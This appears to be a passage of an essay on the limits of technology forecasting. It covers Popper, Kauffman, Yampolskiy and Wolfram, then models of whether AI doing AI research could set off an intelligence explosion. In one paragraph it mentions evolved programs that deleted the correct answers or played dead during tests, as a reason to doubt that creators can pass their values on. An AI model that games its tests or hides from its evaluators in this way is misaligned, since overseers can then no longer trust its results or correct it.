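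Nuclear power reverses the usual pattern, because people foresaw its main civilian use, generating electricity, well before the first commercial plant opened in 1956, but were much worse at forecasting its cost. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three, according to Farmer and Lafond, while the actual cost rose. Kahn and Wiener's list also included nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, which became one of its worst-rated items. Engineers had tested such explosions, but Kahn and Wiener did not account for how few people would want canals that were radioactive.

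Cost trends therefore seem more predictable than uses, but the evidence about uses is weaker. Farmer and Lafond tested thousands of cost forecasts against a stated margin of error. Nobody has done the same for uses, partly because it is unclear how to count them. The claim that forecasters miss uses more often therefore depends mainly on examples like Dixon's.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Social effects may be even harder to foresee. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

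Leaded petrol shows how a technology becomes hard to change. American companies began selling it in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Manufacturers then designed engines that needed it, and refineries were built to supply it. When governments began to phase it out in the 1970s, they had to deal with millions of existing cars. The last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

But in 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He was in effect describing the dilemma that Collingridge set out 55 years later. The industry disputed the danger, and officials found the evidence insufficient to ban the product. The failure was therefore more in agreeing how to respond to an uncertain warning than in foreseeing the harm.

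Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct later and keeping alternatives available, rather than trying to predict better. This advice matters more if technologies spread faster, because people can have less time to react even if their foresight is as good as before. Suppose a product has a harmful effect that takes ten years to become visible. If the product takes thirty years to reach everyone, most people may still be able to avoid it when the evidence arrives, but if it takes three, everyone will already have been using it for seven years.

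### Long-range predictions about AI

Predictions about advanced AI combine these difficulties because they concern a system that doesn't exist yet and its effects on a whole society. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about whether such AI will transform society come less from technical knowledge than from different views of history. People disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, what period a prediction should cover, and whether past trends will continue.

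Fisher and Severini trace one of these views to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams used the rate at which coal output doubled as a measure of progress and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. But the coal figures showed only exponential growth, so he could not have derived a date from them.

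Fisher and Severini note that in 1983 Vinge was more certain that the singularity would come than about the technical processes that would produce it, which he thought could not yet be predicted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the weaker claim that a transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. This claim is easier to defend, but we still have to judge whether both conditions hold, and successful cost forecasts are little evidence of whether superintelligence is feasible.

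In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from as early as the 1950s. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and so did failed predictions when compared with those whose dates had not yet come. Repeatedly predicting that human-level AI is about twenty years away may eventually prove right, but it gives little information about when it will arrive.

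## Arguments that foresight is impossible in principle

Better data and methods might improve technology forecasts, but some philosophers and scientists argue that some predictions are impossible with any method. If their arguments apply to technology, parts of its future cannot be foreseen, and it is important to know which.

### Popper on knowledge we do not have yet

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, directed his argument against what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws or trends from which one can predict its course. One of his main targets was Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. According to Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had developed his main criticisms by 1935 but claimed an actual refutation only in a preface of 1957. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's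 "Historicism"*, sets out the steps. The essential ones are these:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

McDonough illustrates this with the English economist Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not allow for what people would later learn about farming and birth control. A prediction can even undermine itself by adding to what people know. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn why he expected their workers to revolt, and change their practices in time to prevent it.

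Popper found the second premise convincing because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow", but he admitted that this was not a proof. His proof rests on the claim, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Suppose a computer will finish a calculation at noon. It cannot announce the answer at eleven, because it will not have the answer until noon. A faster computer could announce it at eleven, but Popper applied the claim to whole societies. If the faster computer belongs to the same society, that society has the answer sooner and has not predicted it.

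This seems right, but it rules out only predicting the full content of a discovery before anyone makes it. People can still predict that a discovery will come, and even part of what it will be. The discovery of Neptune, one of Popper's favourite examples of successful science, was predicted in this way. In the 1840s, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier worked out from oddities in the orbit of Uranus where an unknown planet should be. They could not have described its moons, but they predicted enough for an astronomer to know where to look, and Johann Galle found Neptune close to the predicted position.

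The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. History depends on new knowledge, but some features of history don't depend on the details of that knowledge. Farmer and Lafond could forecast the price of solar panels without knowing which improvements would lower it. An engineer can say that no engine in 2100 will give out more energy than it takes in, unless physicists are wrong about the conservation of energy.

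Popper himself accepted some social predictions. He distinguished conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, Y will follow", from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. Economists can make conditional predictions when they specify the conditions precisely. Astronomers can turn such predictions into prophecies, such as the date of an eclipse, because they also know that the conditions will hold. Popper thought long-term prophecy was possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and repetitive, like the solar system, and technology has none of these properties.

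Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change, as the growth rate of world population did in the 1960s. This is a good reason not to be certain about Moore's law, but a weaker objection to a forecast with a margin of error, and Popper agreed that trends can be useful in practice. Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. A forecaster who describes tendencies escapes Popper's argument, but needs to attach probabilities to them, or nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong.

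### Functions that nobody can list

Popper assumed that we don't know which possibility will come true. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that in evolution we don't even know what the possibilities are:

1. To derive a system's course from a law, one must first state which quantities can vary and what limits them.
2. In evolution, the quantities that matter are the functions of the parts of living things, and evolution keeps adding new ones.
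3. Nobody can list the new functions beforehand.
4. Therefore no law fixes the course of evolution.

Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, explains the first premise with seven balls on a billiard table. Each ball has two coordinates of position and two of momentum, so 28 numbers describe any state the balls can be in, and the edges of the table limit where they can go. One can calculate how the balls will move from these numbers, the table's edges and Newton's laws.

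Longo and colleagues trace the swim bladder, which lets a fish hover without sinking or rising, to the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs and left a sac that held both air and water, which could then evolve into an organ for controlling buoyancy. A list of everything lungs did before then would not have included buoyancy control. Once the swim bladder existed, a worm or bacterium might evolve to live in it, though natural selection had not favoured the bladder for that reason. Longo and colleagues say the bladder "enables" the worm but does not cause it.

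They conclude that we can't even assign probabilities to the outcomes, because we can't list what the outcomes might be. With a die, we can give each face a one-in-six chance before the throw because we know there are six faces.

But a forecaster can group all the unlisted outcomes as "something new" and estimate how often something new turns up. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 moths, and 40 species appear only once in her catch. The chance that the next moth belongs to a species she hasn't caught yet is then about 40 in 1,000, although she can't name the species. The method assumes that the next moth comes from the same population as the others. That is reasonable for one night, but not for the next three million years, over which Longo and colleagues ask whether anyone could name all the possible changes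 of function in humans.

Kauffman extends the argument to technology. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and someone could tie it to a stick, spear fish with it and rent out the spear for a share of the catch. He also tells a story, which he admits may not be true, about engineers designing a tractor. Its heavy engine broke every chassis they put it on, until one engineer noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis itself. His third example is a man in Tokyo whose tiny flat was full of books. The man scanned the books into his iPad, sold them, and then built a business doing the same for other people, which is surely not a use Apple designed the iPad for.

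Kauffman infers that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver, because their number is indefinite and they have no natural order. This doesn't quite follow. In principle, a computer could print, in alphabetical order, every string of up to 200 letters and spaces, which would include every use that someone can describe that briefly in English. Nearly all the other strings would be gibberish, though, and nobody knows a mechanical way to pick out the uses that would work. Longo and colleagues partly answer this objection to Kauffman by arguing that a new function may need new words whose meaning depends on circumstances that don't exist yet. But people can often explain a new function in old words, for example as "a sac that stops a fish from sinking".

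The claim that no law determines the course of evolution could mean that physical events themselves are undetermined. It could also be a claim only about our descriptions of the world, in which case a law could still govern every atom, but no law written in terms of functions, such as breathing or floating, could determine what happens.

Longo and colleagues seem mostly to be talking about descriptions. They call functions and niches "epistemic" and say that physicists invent the spaces in which they describe motion. They also accept that physics could explain how an existing heart works. They do say that mutations can be random quantum events, which would leave the physical course of evolution undetermined. But Kauffman notes that quantum mechanics determines the set of possible results of a measurement, even if it doesn't determine which one occurs. So the possibilities are fixed at the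 level of atoms.

Ray's Tierra program shows that new functions can appear in a system whose rules determine everything that happens. Its memory has a finite number of possible states, and a program of this kind repeats a run exactly if its random-number generator starts from the same number. Ray did not write parasitism into the rules, yet parasites appeared. So new functions are not evidence that a system escapes physical law.

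This is little help to forecasters, who cannot calculate a market for tractors from the motions of atoms and have to think in terms of uses. They cannot list every possibility, but they can name some. Longo and colleagues accept that octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes, probably because they faced similar constraints, and that physical forces shape organs such as lungs and blood vessels. People also described flying machines centuries before anyone built one that worked.

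### Predicting a mind better than one's own

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations led to minds they could not imagine. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof by contradiction of a more precise claim, that people can't consistently predict the specific actions of such a mind even if they know its goals. It amounts to this:

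1. Suppose a person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can predict every decision.

The idea that a lesser intelligence can't predict all the decisions of a greater one is known as Vinge's Principle.

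The third step is the weak one. Someone with a second copy of a program could run it on the same inputs and learn each decision in advance without understanding any of them. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy is making the prediction, but then the proof applies only to people without such help. People can also predict decisions from someone's habits, as a canteen cook who is no good at physics might always know what a physicist will order for lunch.

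Even if the proof works, it rules out only perfect prediction. When a chess player is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict that move as well as a grandmaster can. Yampolskiy agrees that people may still do better than chance.

They can also often predict the result. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would choose on each turn. They did know that it would try to win. They could not be sure it would succeed, since it had lost to Kasparov the year before, but with a bigger gap in strength the winner is hardly in doubt. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players, gives the stronger player an expected share of the points equal to

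1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the difference in rating. A program rated 800 points above its opponent should take about 99 per cent of the points. The calculation uses only the results of earlier games, so anyone can make it without being able to suggest a single good move.

Yampolskiy says one can measure unpredictability as Bayesian surprise, or how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Suppose a spectator thinks a game-playing program is equally likely to make any of 20 moves. Seeing the move it plays gives log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of surprise. If the spectator is 99 per cent sure the program will win, seeing it win gives only about 0.014 bits.

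The chess example is unusually easy to predict, because everyone knows the goal and the moves don't affect anything outside the board. Yampolskiy points out that people may know a real system's goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better, and that most ways of reaching a goal have harmful side effects. Someone who correctly predicts that a system will cure a disease may still not know what it will use up or damage in the process.

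Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comments on Vinge's essay. Bostrom thought that people could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligence from the values of the superintelligence's creators, because the new minds would have the technology to make the world fit those values. This assumes that the creators succeed in passing on their values. The evolved programs that deleted the correct answers or played dead during tests are a reason to doubt that.

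The quantum physicist Michael Nielsen suggested working out what the laws of physics exclude. For example, contributors to Arbital, a reference site on AI theory, argue that people know enough chemistry to expect that even an arbitrarily clever agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. They are much less confident about human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. They also note that a system can be unpredictable without being more intelligent than people, if it searches among options that people find hard to handle. GenProg, which deleted the answer files, is an example of such a system.

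In a 1998 debate, Hal Finney replied to the strongest version of Vinge's claim with the example of a butterfly, which can predict humans well enough for its purposes using a simple model of large animals. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might likewise give people some simple, correct conclusions about superhuman minds.

The comparison is less reassuring because the butterfly's model is a product of evolution. The butterfly's ancestors met large animals for millions of years, and the ones that failed to flee left fewer offspring. The model works on humans because humans resemble those animals in the relevant way. Insects can fail badly when people introduce something new, as moths do around street lamps. People would have no such history with superhuman minds, so they would have to predict from general principles. Their predictions would be most reliable where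 the new minds faced familiar constraints, as in the case of lead and gold.

### Processes without a shortcut

Even someone who knows a system's rules and exact state may be unable to predict it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do without running it. An argument from this idea to technology would go as follows:

1. A prediction has to arrive before the event, so it needs a quicker way to the result than the process itself.
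2. Some processes have no quicker way. To know their state after a million steps, one has to carry out a million steps.
3. Technological development is such a process.
4. Therefore nobody can know its outcome beforehand.

Wolfram's best-known examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. In rule 30, a cell with a white left neighbour becomes black if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. A cell with a black left neighbour becomes black only if both of these are white. If the first row has a single black cell and each new row is drawn below the last, the column under that cell soon looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether the column's cells can be calculated by a shortcut, so irreducibility was still a conjecture even in his standard example.

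Irreducibility is different from chaos, which Henri Poincaré found in the motion of three bodies under gravity. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow. If an error of one millimetre doubles every day, it passes 1,000 kilometres after 30 days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Rule 30 has no measurement error, because every cell is exactly black or white, but each step must still be calculated.

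Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can determine for every program whether it will behave in a certain way, such as printing a 7. People can still answer the question for many individual programs, such as one with no instruction to print anything. Running a program doesn't always give an answer, since one that hasn't printed a 7 after a year might still print it the next day.

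Nobody has shown the third premise, that technological development as a whole is irreducible. It would be hard to show, because nobody can write down the rules of a society as they can write down rule 30. The premise may well be true of the details. Researchers can run evolving programs overnight to see what they do, but they can't run a copy of the world economy faster than the real one.

The conclusion can still fail, because irreducible physical processes can be predictable "at a coarse-grained level of description", as the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found in work that Yampolskiy quotes. They constructed simpler cellular automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the original ones without the small-scale details.

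Another simple automaton, rule 146, shows how this can work. A cell is black in the next row if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it is white. From a random start, this produces an irregular pattern. But three neighbouring cells can all be black only if those three and the cell on each side of them were all black in the previous row. A solid black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end at every step. If the longest stretch in the starting row has 99 cells, no three neighbouring cells will all be black from step 49 onwards, however irregular the rest of the pattern is.

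The prediction is exact and needs no simulation, but it doesn't cover the irregular part of the pattern. Coarse-grained prediction helps only when it keeps the features that matter to the person asking. An electricity company could use a forecast that solar panels would keep getting cheaper, even without the details. But a forecast that phones would keep getting better would have been much less useful to a camera maker, who needed to know that people would stop buying cameras.

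Despite his argument about functions, Kauffman expects some broad features to be predictable. He relies on a result about random networks by the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi. Suppose someone has a million buttons and keeps tying random pairs together with thread. After 400,000 threads, the largest connected cluster contains only a few hundred buttons. After 750,000, about 58 per cent of the buttons belong to one cluster. This large cluster starts to form when there are half as many threads as buttons, and one can predict that without knowing which pairs the threads join.

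Kauffman similarly argues that a sufficiently varied mixture of chemicals should contain a set whose members help produce one another, whatever the chemicals are. Experiments support this only in part. Chemists have made such a set of nine small proteins, but they designed it. In another experiment, such sets formed spontaneously from pieces of RNA, but the pieces came from molecules that had already evolved to speed up reactions.

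### What the arguments rule out

The table shows how far each argument reaches if its sound parts apply to technology.

| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Stating a discovery in full before anyone makes it | Rates of improvement, physical limits and the arrival of some discovery |
| Longo and colleagues | A complete list of future uses, and any law that needs one | Naming some likely uses and estimating how often new ones appear |
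| Yampolskiy | Unaided prediction of every decision of a more intelligent agent | Predicting some decisions, and results when the goal is known |
| Wolfram | Knowing the details of an irreducible process without running it | Broad features that follow a simpler rule |

None of these arguments shows that technology speeds up, and only Yampolskiy's depends on how advanced a system is. Longo and colleagues' argument applies even to a screwdriver, whose uses nobody can list, and Wolfram's applies to rule 30, which is simpler than any machine. Neither can therefore show that advanced technology is harder to foresee than simple technology. Popper's argument could help to show this if new knowledge shapes society more strongly as technology advances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the link between new knowledge and society as growing stronger. But his logic applies equally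 to a society with simple technology, such as one that has just invented the plough.

Some predictions may be too hard to make in practice even though these arguments don't rule them out. The arguments allow for forecasting an invention's date more than ten years ahead, but few such forecasts in Fye and colleagues' study came close to the actual date. They also allow for predicting the main uses of a new product, but a forecaster who names five likely uses can't be sure that the most important one is among them.

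## Whether AI that does AI research will speed itself up

AI companies now use AI systems to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for newer ones. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Economists and AI researchers have since worked out how strong this feedback would have to be to cause one, and can compare their results with what the companies report about their own research.

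### When feedback makes growth accelerate

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

- *A* is the quality of AI software, for example how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power.
- *E* is research effort, roughly the number of researchers.
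- λ measures how much progress depends on effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress.
- β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the quality of the software halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI systems do all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β), which rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β.

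Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is the number of times the software's quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With full automation, each doubling of quality also doubles the effort, so growth accelerates if *r* is above 1, stays exponential if it is 1, and slows if it is below 1. The table shows three cases in which β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

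| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the one before | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| Time to improve 1,024-fold | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Time to reach infinity | 7.7 years | Never | Never |

The ratios 0.87 and 1.15 are 2^−0.2 and 2^0.2. Even when λ is 0.8, the software becomes a thousand times better in 20 years without any human researchers. Full automation can therefore improve software greatly even as progress slows.

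### Why the curve stops short of infinity

When λ is 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 7.7 years. As Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, this can happen only if the time needed to go once around the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. People or AI must build each new system, test it and put it to work. If that always takes at least a month, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, just as it cannot in the step-by-step version of the TAP equation.

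Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation's quality is the square of the previous one's: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. The number of doublings per generation goes from one to two, then four, then eight, but the quality is finite after any number of generations. Ord points out that the usual equation leaves out this kind of growth, because in that equation anything faster than exponential reaches infinity. (He also uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but otherwise has different values.)

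Training runs for the most advanced systems can take three months or more. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 13% less time than the one before, the fourth would take less than three months. Companies can improve a system without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient methods shorten training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either can help.

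They also accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software cannot improve beyond computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are, and progress could accelerate for a while before they matter.

### Estimates of the returns

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent ranges are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last excludes values below 1.

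Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent doublings of training efficiency have, the growth rate would increase tenfold in about 17 months, and progress that now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. *r* determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, β would be about 0.72 and the tenfold increase would take about 23 months.

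The historical data also come from years in which computing power grew very fast. Attributing gains from better hardware to researchers makes the estimate of *r* too high. Ho and Whitfill counted the people publishing in a field as its researchers, which could make their estimate too high or too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a system's initial training, which probably makes *r* too low.

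*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. But this measure of effort includes computing power for experiments as well as people. If only the number of researchers grew, the return would be below 1, which would put the two papers' estimates on opposite sides of the threshold.

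Neither estimate comes from a change as large as the one AI could bring. Economists have mostly tested these models on technologies that grew by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so OpenAI could in theory run 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The calculation assumes that systems as good as expert researchers will cost no more to run than today's systems.

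### Whether computing power becomes the limit

The equation leaves out everything except software and researchers. Thorstad objects that progress can stall on whichever part of the process is hardest to improve, and that growth uses up physical resources. Computing power is an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck in AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 10 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on the final training of its products. Experiments used most of the rest, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips to run theirs.

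Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. The answer depends on how large the experiments have to be. If small experiments show what will work in the largest systems, automated researchers can make progress with the chips they have. If experiments have to grow along with the largest systems, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. Greater efficiency doesn't remove this limit, because it lets developers train larger systems as well as run more experiments on the same chips, and the experiments then have to grow too. Cunningham and colleagues call the study's findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues say the question needs more data.

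Some improvements also work only with enough computing power. The transformer, the design behind most language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but little in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* measures the improvements and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further, even to a million, adds nothing unless *T* also increases.

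AI can also run out of things to improve. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45 per cent, but making it infinitely efficient cuts the total by only 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then slows again.

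The companies could escape some of these limits by buying more chips. Better systems bring in more revenue, which pays for the computing power to build still better ones. This loop could accelerate progress even if better software alone could not, but it is slower, because new factories and data centres take years to build. It can also run into opposition. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

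### How much AI research AI now does

Most of the evidence on automation comes from the companies that sell these systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 let AI agents edit whole files. It reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that, according to ratings by its own models, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

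OpenAI reports that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which could mean a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Researchers are using the agents much more, but the chart doesn't measure how much faster their research goes.

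Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card (a safety and capability report) of Claude Mythos Preview said the model made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave factors of 1.4 to 2. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a 2025 METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

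METR has also tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing power each to improve an already fast version. Agents have made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder.

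*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that does AI research to a robot that helps people pick apples but reaches only the low branches. If this comparison is right, the agent will contribute less later than its early successes suggest, because it makes the easy improvements first.

### Whether progress has sped up

METR measures AI progress by a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Chan and colleagues say that the horizon at first doubled about every seven months but has doubled about every three months since 2024. Other recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

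METR's current tasks are too short to measure the newest systems well. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Forecasts also depend heavily on how often the horizon doubles. If it was 16 hours in March 2026, doubling every seven months would bring it to about six weeks of full-time work by mid-2028, while doubling every four months would bring it to about ten months.

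The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. Epoch found that after April 2024 the best score rose about 15 points a year, almost twice as fast as before. With data up to September 2026, the rate is about 14 points a year. The index shows one increase in pace and then a steady rise.

Progress sped up in 2024 by both measures, about two years before the period in which Anthropic says AI's share of its research rose from 1 to 26 per cent. Automated research is unlikely to have caused that speed-up. If the recent automation had already produced a large further acceleration, the index would probably have risen faster in 2026, but it did not.

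Known inputs can account for the index's rise without any such feedback. Each doubling of effective computing power, which combines hardware with more efficient software, adds about 4.5 points to the index. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year and that software efficiency has tripled each year. Together, these would add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the observed rise. The match is rough because figures for training since 2024 are uncertain.

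The index also illustrates another of Thorstad's objections, that exponential growth in computing power often brings only linear gains in performance. Progress could still accelerate if each additional point on the index makes AI much more useful for research.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The American writer Ramez Naam reached a similar view that month in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", which interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Neither finding rules out a smaller acceleration, and systems that don't improve on one set of tasks can still improve on others.

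### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each point on Epoch's index would have to increase research effort for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. Making software 1 per cent more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points. If the return to research is 1, progress accelerates when that rise increases research effort by more than 1 per cent, so a full point must increase it by more than about 15 per cent.

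Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's staff survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make programmers more productive. If productivity has since quadrupled, it has grown by about 9 per cent per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, it would have had to grow about ninefold. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

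The threshold depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate of threefold a year, but they also list others. The table repeats their calculation for four of these estimates, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
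| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9 per cent, which reverses the conclusion. The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and weaker evidence about whether it will be next year.

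Chan and colleagues agree that automation has not reached the threshold, but they expect that newer systems are getting close. Chan's co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan notes in *The window for action may close* (2026) that they wrote in a personal capacity.

The papers define "intelligence explosion" differently, so they disagree less than their wording suggests. Chan and colleagues mean an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues mean growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Someone could expect the first and rule out the second without contradiction.

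An acceleration might also be limited to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think it most likely to start in work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then improve rapidly at making software more efficient without becoming much better at, say, running a hospital. Some measures of AI ability would rise extremely fast while others hardly changed.

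### Mistaking automation for acceleration

The most common error is to treat a high level of automation as evidence that progress is accelerating. Suppose a company's systems gain 15 points a year on Epoch's index, and the company gives a quarter of its research to AI that does the work almost instantly. If its staff move to the remaining three quarters, research goes about a third faster, and the gain could rise to 20 points a year. The gain then stays at that level until the company automates more. The company could truthfully report every year that AI does a quarter of its research, even though the pace rose only once.

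AI progress may not speed up at all if improvements become harder to find as AI automates research. Chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep their products improving at a steady rate, and AI companies might similarly need automation to maintain their present pace.

Forecasts of automated AI research are also easily mistaken for forecasts of faster progress. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives at least a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave an 8 per cent chance. Much changed in the nine months between these forecasts, but they also concern different events. AI could become able to build its own successor without that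 growth rate tripling. The American think tank IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research, but says that how much this will speed up progress is less well understood.

Steady progress does not show that the feedback is weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones, but this can begin before any acceleration is visible. For example, with a λ of 1.2 and a β of 1, each doubling is only 13 per cent shorter than the last, which noisy data could easily hide for the first few doublings.

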